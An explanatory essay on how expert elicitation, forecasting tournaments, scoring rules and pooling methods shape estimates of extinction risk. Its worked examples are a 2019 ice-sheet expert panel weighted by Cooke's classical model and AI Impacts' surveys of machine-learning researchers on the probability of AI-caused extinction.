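# Estimating the risk of human extinction: expert elicitation, forecasting tournaments and how their design shapes the numbers

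## Probability forecasts, scoring and the pooling of opinions

An estimate of the risk of human extinction is a probability that the species will die out within a stated period, often by 2100 or within a century. The dangers include nuclear war, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Researchers and funders quote these estimates when they argue over which dangers deserve money and attention. Almost all of the estimates come from asking people, which means someone had to choose the people, word the question and decide how to combine the answers.

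### Why extinction has no usable base rate

An insurer can price fire cover from a base rate, the frequency of fires in similar houses, but a forecaster of human extinction has no past cases to count. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead used the length of time humans have survived, which is at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so that rate is a likely upper bound but a less certain one. Over a century, the two bounds equal extinction risks of roughly 0.7% and 0.1%.

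One objection is survivorship bias, because only a species that has lasted a long time can date its own fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias, and in their simplest model it raises the upper bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly scientific observers tend to emerge. The correction fails only if observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the team thought implausible.

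The paper's bound covers only natural risks, not dangers that earlier humans did not face. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and by the same formula and one-in-ten standard, surviving that long makes only extinction rates above about 3% a year look unlikely. At 3% a year humanity would have about one chance in twenty of surviving a century, so the record rules out almost none of the rates that people argue over. The record is even shorter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI. Estimates of these risks therefore rest on judgment. Even adding up the probabilities of listed hazards would mean guessing each one, and the list might omit something.

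### Two traditions of asking

Engineers and hazard scientists faced this problem early, when they had to estimate the risk of reactor failures and volcanic eruptions from few or no records. They turned to expert elicitation, in which people who know the subject go through a structured procedure and give probabilities or ranges. Protocols differ in how the experts interact and how much weight each one gets. Some weight experts by their performance on test questions with known answers.

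Forecasting tournaments instead start from track records. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts how the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups between 2011 and 2015 to forecast hundreds of geopolitical and economic events. One question, which *Compromising improves forecasting* reproduces, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. Most questions resolved within a year, so IARPA could check the answers. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, thousands of people made over a million forecasts. One team borrowed from the elicitation tradition, using a protocol known as IDEA in which small groups made estimates, justified them and shared evidence.

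The Good Judgment Project won. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led it and drew its forecasters from online volunteers. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credited the win to training against cognitive biases, teams and prediction markets, elite teams of the best forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts.

The members of those elite teams were the superforecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how they were selected. After a season of about nine months with over 100 questions, everyone was ranked by accuracy and roughly the top 2% were chosen. Some of them could have ranked that high by luck. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) reports that in a 100-question contest, a forecaster whose typical error is 15 percentage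 points beats one whose typical error is 20 points only about 75% of the time. If the top 2% had been picked mainly by luck, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average in the next season. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this did not happen in either of two successive years. Some of their continued accuracy may have come from working with one another in the elite teams.

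So forecasting skill looks real, at least on questions that resolve within about a year. Whether it carries over to extinction is much less clear. Tournament forecasters are usually advised to start with how often roughly similar events have happened, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists this "outside view" among the practices associated with accuracy. Forecasters of extinction have no such frequency to start from. Domain experts have a different weakness, which is that their expertise doesn't establish that they forecast well. Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish expertise, which can be seen on a résumé, from forecasting skill, which only a scored record can show. They rank expertise as roughly the weakest predictor of accuracy among their five families of skill measures.

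### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Ranking forecasters requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Take a yes/no question. Let q be the stated probability of "yes", and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error (q − x)², and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened: ln q after a "yes", ln(1 − q) after a "no". Its maximum is zero and its unit is the nat. (Many authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier score and changes no ranking.)

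Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is p and says q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, and the average works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = p. For the logarithmic score, the expectation is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is positive when q < p and negative when q > p, so the expected score is again best at q = p.

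Some scores that look reasonable are improper, including absolute error. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected error is p + q(1 − 2p), which shrinks as q shrinks whenever p is below one half. Someone who believed in a 1% chance of extinction would therefore do best to report zero. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that a betting-style score, which researchers had used to rank earthquake models, is improper in a subtler way when there are three or more competitors. If most rivals forecast too high, a model improves its expected score by forecasting below the true probability.

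A tournament can measure accuracy even when nobody knows the true probabilities, because the term p(1 − p) in the Brier formula is the same for every contestant. Over many questions, the difference between two people's scores therefore reflects the difference in their errors.

Forecasters are calibrated if about 20% of the events to which they give a 20% probability happen, and likewise at every other probability. Someone who gives every question the overall average frequency can be perfectly calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones, so analysts also measure discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do occur. Checking calibration near 0.1% requires thousands of resolved forecasts, since even 10,000 calibrated forecasts at that level would yield only about ten events.

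### What happens to the scores near zero

In a contest with a mixed set of questions, a tenfold error about a rare disaster affects a forecaster's Brier score much less than a small error about an election. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Her expected Brier loss is higher than if she had said 0.1%, but only by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 60% on an ordinary question whose true chance is 70% raises the expected loss by 0.01, over 120 times as much.

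On the logarithmic score the same tenfold error has an expected cost of

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0067 nats.

Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 70% adds about 0.022 nats to the expected penalty, only three times as much. The logarithmic score depends on ratios of probabilities, while the Brier score depends on differences.

If an event's true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who calls it impossible has a better expected Brier score than one who says 0.3%, because the score depends on differences and zero is closer to the true value. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from examples like this that the score cannot be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts. This criticism is fair for extinction questions but too strong as a general verdict. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving an event zero probability is unlimited if the event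 happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommended logarithmic scoring for this reason in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for extinction-risk tournaments.

Even with better incentives, it takes many questions to tell which forecasts of rare events are accurate. In a contest of 100 independent questions, each with a true chance of 0.1%, nothing happens about 90% of the time, and a forecaster who said 0.1% then beats one who said 1%, as they should. If the true chance is 1%, nothing happens in about 37% of contests, and the forecaster who said 0.1% wins those too, despite being ten times too low, because the lower forecast scores better under either score when no event occurs. About 300 such questions would have to pass without an event before a forecast of 1% began to look doubtful by the usual 5% standard.

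Serafini and colleagues analysed a harder comparison, between forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033%. Even with 10,000 trials, and assuming that 0.1% was correct, the Brier score gave no statistically clear preference in 79% of cases, and the logarithmic score gave none in 70%. Both comparisons use only the number of events from the data, so changing the score cannot add much. An extinction question can also never be scored as a "yes", because nobody would be left to score it.

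Asking for a quantity, such as the number of deaths, does not remove the difficulty. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reports that the most popular score for numerical forecasts cannot distinguish between forecasts that treat extremes differently, and suggests that proper scores in general may not be adequate for this purpose.

Some scholars would deliberately abandon propriety when scoring forecasts of extinction risk. They argue that underestimating such a risk is a worse mistake than overestimating it, so the score should penalise underestimates more. Karger and colleagues disagreed. They thought a lopsided score would confuse forecasters and make the results less credible, and that policymakers can apply the extra caution themselves once they have an unbiased number. This division of labour seems right to me, though it assumes that policymakers will act on a probability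 well below 1%.

### Five forecasts and three answers

Suppose five people put the chance of extinction by some date at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean is 11.2%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 0.9%. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The three rules also respond differently to small changes in the panel.

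| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five forecasts as given | 1% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 1% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 1% | 11.2% | 0.35% |
| A sixth person joins and says 5% | 3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecast, with the 50% forecast contributing 10 of its 11.2 percentage points. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low forecasts, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes it zero. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, but it can jump when one more person joins a panel whose forecasts have a gap in the middle.

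The correct pooling rule depends on the kind of disagreement. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) sets out the conditions for two reports. Averaging is right when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If each of the five forecasters has a one-in-five chance of holding the correct picture of the world, and each number is right given that picture, then the probability of extinction is 11.2%, even though only one forecaster gave a figure as high as 50%.

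Taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging log-odds, and is also called logarithmic pooling. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exact when the reports repeat the same evidence, and also when two forecasters with independent evidence have each doubled their log-odds through overconfidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a more intuitive reason to favor it, which is that it gives real weight to experts' low probabilities, while an ordinary average barely reflects them. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) matches pooling methods to proper scoring rules, and pairs logarithmic pooling with the logarithmic score. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) adds that logarithmic pooling has done very well on real forecasting data, which can come only from questions that have resolved.

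If the forecasters hold independent pieces of evidence, both kinds of average are not extreme enough. If two people start from even odds and each reaches 80% on separate evidence, their combined forecast should be 94%. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a pooled forecast further towards 0 or 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier proofs that the plain average is on average not extreme enough, and extremizing improved scores in geopolitical tournaments. But it can badly distort forecasts of extinction. Doubling the average log-odds of the five forecasts would cut the answer from 0.9% to about 0.008%. That would make sense if the five held separate evidence and had begun from even odds. However, people who forecast extinction have mostly read the same arguments and few of them began at 50%, and if they shared a low starting point, extremizing counts it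 more than once.

Most studies of extinction risk report the median, and the table suggests why. One careless or strategic answer cannot move it far, it still works when some answers are zero, and with an odd number of respondents it is the same in percentages, odds or log-odds. The organisers also don't have to specify how the respondents' evidence overlaps. However, the median describes the middle respondent and is not, strictly, the probability that the group as a whole should hold. It can be 1% even if a fifth of the panel answers 50%. The medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people assign two mutually exclusive causes of extinction 1% and 9%, 9% and 1%, and 1% and 1%. The median for each cause is 1%, but the median for the total is 10%.

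### The choices open to a designer

Pooling is the last of six decisions, and the first is whom to ask. Karger and colleagues expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists, and specialists to be better at identifying the early warning signs worth watching. They gave mixed teams even odds of beating both groups.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. "Extinction" may mean that nobody is left or that the population has fallen below 5,000, and "existential catastrophe" also includes outcomes that people survive. Splitting a question into parts can produce a higher total than asking it whole, because people sometimes give a lower probability of war to a whole period than to single years within it.

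A response scale that accepts only whole percentages cannot record an estimate of 0.01%. Karger and colleagues also warned that people tend to overweight a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and neglect it otherwise, so asking the question may itself change the answer.

Rewarding accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult because no one would be alive to receive the reward if extinction occurred. Organisers can pay a flat fee, score short-run questions that stand in for the long-run one, or reward forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. They must also decide how much forecasters discuss the questions, from not at all to months of argument. Discussion spreads information but can also encourage conformity, and Karger and colleagues found that even teams of superforecasters struggled to keep up the habits that guard against it.

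If the organisers publish the individual answers, readers can pool them again by a different rule, but the panel, the wording, the scale, the rewards and the discussion are fixed once the answers have been collected.

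## Weighting experts by test questions: the 2019 ice-sheet study

A median weights every member of a panel equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, thought that weight should depend on performance, and in 1991 he set out the classical model, named for its likeness to classical hypothesis testing. Before they judge the unknown quantity, experts answer seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows and they do not. Those who state their uncertainty accurately on these questions get more weight in the final estimate. Analysts have used the method in hundreds of panels, including one in 2018 on the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. The worst outcomes of that melting have no precedent in modern records and would displace many millions of people.

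### From recruitment to the last answer

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, turned to experts because computer models of ice sheets still leave out or simplify important processes, and satellite records of the ice cover only about 25 years. Cooke was one of the five authors. The team looked for people who had published on ice sheets in the previous five years or so, sought a balance of age, gender and specialism, and tried not to take several people from one research group. They invited 31 people, of whom 13 attended a workshop in Washington in January 2018 and nine attended one near London in February.

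Each workshop lasted two days. The experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered privately, which took them six to eight hours. They began with 16 seed questions. One from an earlier round, in 2012, asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10, which glaciologists can look up but few know from memory. For every question, an expert gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile only one time in twenty.

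The target questions took the same form and covered snowfall, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea, for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica separately, at four dates from 2050 to 2300. The experts answered for a world where warming levels off in 2100 at 2°C above preindustrial temperatures, and again for one where it levels off at 5°C. They also estimated how the processes depend on one another, for instance how likely runoff is to exceed its 95th percentile if discharge has exceeded its own.

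On the second morning, the team presented provisional results and invited the experts to revise their answers, but few did. This was the only round of feedback, whereas a Delphi study would plan several. Bamber and colleagues later excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the definitions or the baseline, which left 20 experts to score.

### The scores and the weights

Three percentiles cut the possible values of a quantity into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are right, the true value has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these probabilities pₖ, and let sₖ be the share of the N seed questions whose true values landed in bin k. The misfit between them is

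T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The statistical accuracy score, C, is the probability that a perfectly accurate expert would have a misfit at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score of 0.001 means that a perfectly accurate expert would do this badly only one time in 1,000.

This method scores an expert's answers as a set, whereas the Brier and logarithmic scores grade each forecast separately and add up the grades. Cooke (2022) gives a reason for this in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. If someone puts the chance of heads at 50% on each of 100 coin tosses, a question-by-question score comes to the same total whether 50 or all 100 tosses land heads, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the forecasts.

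An expert can be statistically accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that holds every panellist's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of that interval taken up by bin k, the expert's information on the question is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

and the score is the average over the seed questions. It is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval, and halving the width of a range roughly doubles it.

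An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a cut-off α, and is zero otherwise. Accuracy scores in a panel differ by factors of thousands or millions, while information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three, so a confident expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by being precise. The cut-off encourages honest answers by making the weight work as a proper score in the long run. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Analysts often set it at 0.01 or 0.05. They can also search for the best value by repeatedly dropping the least accurate expert and scoring the pooled answer of the rest on the seed questions as if it came from another expert. Cooke notes that this search typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

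In a hypothetical example, two members of a larger panel have answered 20 seed questions. To keep the arithmetic short, every question uses a scale from 0 to 100, and each expert repeats their own percentiles for every question.

| | Expert A (vague) | Expert B (precise) |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four bins | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 5, 7, 4 |
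| Statistical accuracy, C | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| Information, I | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.54 | 0.006 |
| Share of weight without a cut-off | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Expert B's 90% ranges contained the true value for only 12 of the 20 test questions. Although B's information score is twice Expert A's, B gets almost no weight, and a cut-off of 0.01 reduces that weight to zero.

Suppose that on a target question A gives 30, 50 and 70, while B gives 70, 80 and 90. A puts the chance of a value above 70 at 5%, and B puts it at 95%. The pooled chance is 50% with equal weights, 6% with performance weights, and 5% with performance weights and the cut-off.

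The number of seed questions matters a good deal. If B had answered ten seed questions and missed at the same rate, with true values falling 2, 3, 3 and 2, the accuracy score would have been about 0.10 and B would have passed. Ten is the usual number, and Cooke concedes that it reveals only gross differences between experts.

The model averages the experts' probability distributions, which gives a different result from averaging their percentiles. The 95th percentiles of A and B average 80, which implies a 5% chance of a value above 80, but averaging the two distributions with equal weights gives a chance of about 27%. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) tested averaged percentiles on the seed questions of 33 panels and found them statistically inaccurate in 18, by the usual 5% standard.

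### What the weights did to the ice-sheet estimates

The accuracy scores of the 20 glaciologists ran from about 0.00000001 to 0.52. Twelve scored below the cut-off of 0.01 and got no weight. Of the eight who passed, six had attended the workshop in Washington and two the one near London. Two of those eight held 58% of the weight between them, and the best-scoring cut-off would have kept only those two. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 so that both workshops would be represented.

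Such failure rates are common. According to *Expert Elicitation*, fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate.

With these weights, the ice sheets add a median of 26 cm to sea level by 2100 on the 2°C path, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 cm. On the 5°C path, the median is 51 cm and the range is 7 to 178 cm. By 2200, the 95th percentile on the 5°C path is 7.5 metres, nearly six times the median.

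The choice of weights changed these numbers by very different amounts, depending on which experts were already in the pool. The figures below are in centimetres for the 5°C path, before the team added the rate of loss already under way in 2000–2010.

| Pool | Median, 2100 | 95th percentile, 2100 | 95th percentile, 2200 | 95th percentile, 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, equal weights | 46 | 179 | 844 | 1,070 |
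| Eight experts, performance weights | 43 | 170 | 735 | 966 |
| All 20, equal weights (processes independent) | 81 | 177 | 672 | 936 |
| Best-scoring cut-off, two experts (processes independent) | 51 | 130 | 482 | 663 |

Among the eight experts who passed, performance weights lowered the 95th percentile by 5% in 2100 and by 10 to 13% later. Using only the top two experts instead of all 20 lowered it by 27 to 29% and cut the median for 2100 by more than a third. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from excluding experts rather than from weighting the remaining ones differently. The upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable because the lower half treats the processes as independent, which by itself thins the upper tail. Treating the three ice sheets as independent would lower the performance-weighted 95th percentile for 2300 from 966 cm to 823 cm.

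Bamber and colleagues gave the equal-weighted pool of all 20 experts an accuracy score of 0.13 on the seed questions, well above the cut-off that 12 of those experts had failed to reach. Pooling helped because combining narrow ranges centred on different values produces a wider range, which is more likely to contain the true answer. The performance-weighted pool of eight experts scored 0.63 and was also more informative.

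### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights nearly always score higher than equal weights on the seed questions. Cooke compared the two in 58 studies carried out between 2006 and 2021, and performance weights had the higher combined score in 53. But the same seed questions had been used to set the weights, which gave performance weights an advantage. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier comparison, in which performance weights won 44 times out of 45, and adds that success was measured with the same formula that produces the weights.

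In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the method performs as well on questions other than the seed questions used to weight the experts, and whether it gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. Cooke (2008) replied that the first issue was the most important one Clemen had raised, and summarised Clemen's view as being that the method's advantage disappears beyond the seed questions.

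Clemen had a point about honesty. The guarantee covers the average over a whole set of questions, so it doesn't rule out dishonest answers to single ones. An expert who knows nothing about 20 seed questions could still get a perfect accuracy score, which requires the true values to be split 1, 9, 9 and 1 among the four bins. On nine questions, she puts the 5th percentile absurdly low and the other two absurdly high. On nine more, she puts the lower two absurdly low and the 95th absurdly high. She sets all three far too high on one question and far too low on the last. An analyst would notice answers like these, but perhaps not a milder version.

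Cross-validation tests Clemen's other question by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the pooled answer on the rest. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani did this for every possible split in 62 studies, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke cite the result as showing a clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke's 2022 review reports that a difference as large as the one in the latest cross-validation would arise by chance less than once in five million times. The researchers who ran these tests acknowledge their limits. The tests cannot include the search for the best cut-off, and splitting ten seed questions in half leaves five for testing, so only 0.25 true values are expected in each outer bin.

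Cooke and his colleagues therefore tried another test, which needs no splitting. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference in skill, and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If experts differed only by luck, the average accuracy of the real panels should be around the 50th percentile of the shuffled ones. Over 58 studies it was at about the 76th. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty. It doesn't show that an analyst with ten or sixteen seed questions can measure the difference well enough to use it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites Bolger and Rowe for this concern. They argued that the weights are themselves uncertain and that equal weights avoid this problem.

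Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one seed question at a time and found that both kinds of pool performed significantly better than the best expert alone. This is a reason for caution about cut-offs that exclude all but one expert. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models in place of human experts and found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when noisy ones were added. This suggests that the choice of pool matters when some experts are unreliable.

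A newer objection concerns the accuracy score itself. The chi-square calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If one shared cause pushes all the true values up, a well-calibrated expert misses them all and looks incompetent. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

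Performance weights probably beat equal weights on further questions of the same kind as the seeds, mainly by removing badly overconfident people. Cooke took part in much of the research supporting this, but Eggstaff's team worked separately. Researchers have rarely measured the advantage on the target questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, say that doing so is seldom possible because the quantities that panels are asked about usually stay unknown for too long.

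### Seed questions for extinction

A seed question needs an answer that the analyst knows, and it must resemble the target question closely enough for skill on one to indicate skill on the other. The ice-sheet study could use questions about glaciers, but the resemblance was only partial. A good estimate of Iceland's ice balance in 2010 is weak evidence that an expert can predict what West Antarctica would do in a world 5°C warmer.

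For extinction, an analyst might use test questions about the death tolls of past epidemics, false alarms in nuclear warning systems or next year's progress in AI. Nobody has shown which of these, if any, is close to the target question. Showing it directly would require checking whether people who do well on the test questions also forecast extinction well, and the accuracy of extinction forecasts can never be checked. Studies of extinction risk have used resolved short-run questions as a substitute, but these also leave open whether people who answer them accurately forecast extinction well.

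The gap does more harm when experts disagree as widely as they do about extinction. The classical model can give most of the weight to two people, as it did in the ice-sheet study. If a panel were split between estimates of 0.1% and 20%, the combined estimate could then depend on which side happened to include the best scorers on a set of epidemic questions.

Extinction also lies further out in the tail than the percentiles the model scores. These are the 5th, 50th and 95th, and the model spreads the 5% beyond each outer percentile evenly to the end of the interval. An outcome with a probability of 1% or 0.1% falls inside that stretch, where the experts' answers and scores provide no information. Asking for a 99.9th percentile would not help much, because checking calibration that far out takes thousands of questions, and related questions provide less information than the same number of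 independent ones. Calleo calculates that, in Cooke's usual format, if every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

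## Surveying thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys thousands of people for about 15 minutes each, whereas the ice-sheet team spent two days with each group of experts. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning venues, asking when AI will reach various milestones and how it will affect society. The most quoted result is the respondents' estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

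The newest edition of the survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main figures. The team wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five conferences or in one journal, and 2,052 replied, about 10%. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 were left. On the general question about extinction, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

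*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes that earlier edition, which had 2,778 respondents and much the same design. Respondents filled in the survey online, without discussing the questions or seeing one another's answers. The team offered each of them $50, or a donation of the same size, regardless of their answers, so they had no financial reason to distort their forecasts and no particular reason to work hard at them. Unlike the glaciologists, they answered no test questions, and every answer counted equally.

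Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short. Random assignment also let the team run experiments by giving different groups different versions of a question. Any difference in their answers too large to be chance had to come from the wording or from the questions that came before.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Every version of the question begins "What probability do you put on" and concerns the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ in the stated cause and in whether there is a deadline. Each respondent saw only one version.

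| Cause and deadline in the question | Median and mean, 2022 | Median and mean, 2023 | Respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% | 1,321 |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% | 661 |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | not asked | 5%, 14.4% | 655 |

In the 2024 edition, the mean over all three versions was 18.2%.

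The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability in both years. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. People often find a specific story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it, and here the median was twice as high for the specific one.

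The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Taken literally, the answers put nearly nine tenths of the risk in the next century, but many respondents may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The survey separately asked all respondents to suppose that machines outperformed humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. If anything, the mean should have been higher than on the direct question, because here the arrival of very advanced AI is a given and the worst category isn't limited to extinction and disempowerment. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes probably restrains people who would otherwise write down 50% or 80%.

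Whether researchers seem to have become less worried also depends on the question format. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the direct question rose slightly.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace's 2025 reply to critics, emphasises that the median was 5% or 10% in every edition up to 2023 and on every version of the question. This is good evidence that the figure doesn't depend on one particular wording. But every version asked for a percentage. In another study, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the organisers showed them examples of long odds and asked for odds instead. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which the median answer to a similar question was 2%.

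### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The median was 5%, so an answer could be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, contributing at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must have averaged at least 27%. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 27%.

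So the mean depends mostly on how high the worried half's estimates are, while the median, which newspapers usually quote as the view of the field, barely reflects those estimates. The answers vary widely even without the extremes. In 2023 the middle half spanned 19 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

The median also exaggerates the change between 2023 and 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers. If few choose anything between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other once the share answering at least 10% passes one half. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version, and 51% in 2024 for the three versions together. The median for the general question doubled because a modestly larger share of people answered at least 10%, while the mean rose by about two percentage points.

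### Two dates for nearly the same event

The wording made a much bigger difference when AI Impacts asked for dates. It defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

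In every edition of the survey, respondents have predicted that full automation of occupations will come decades after high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task. Full automation should come no later than that point, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation, or very nearly.

| Edition | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
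|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

To get these dates, the team asks each respondent for three points, each a year and a probability. It fits a smooth curve through each respondent's points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not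 when they read about tasks, or have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents chose not to think too hard. He asks whether they really expect AI to be able to do everything better than humans and then sit unused for generations. His criticism may be a little unfair, since no respondent saw both questions side by side with time to reconcile them, but it is consistent with the survey taking only 16 minutes.

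The choice of question also matters for public debate. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis of the 2023 answers, found that the earlier date has been reported far more widely than the later one. It proposes combining the two into a single estimate.

The other experiment on dates changed only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the probability of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. In 2023, the probability of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% after 17 years with the first form and after 34 years with the second. The team could not tell which was more accurate, so it weighted them equally. The published date of 2047 therefore falls between the two results, roughly 2040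 and 2057.

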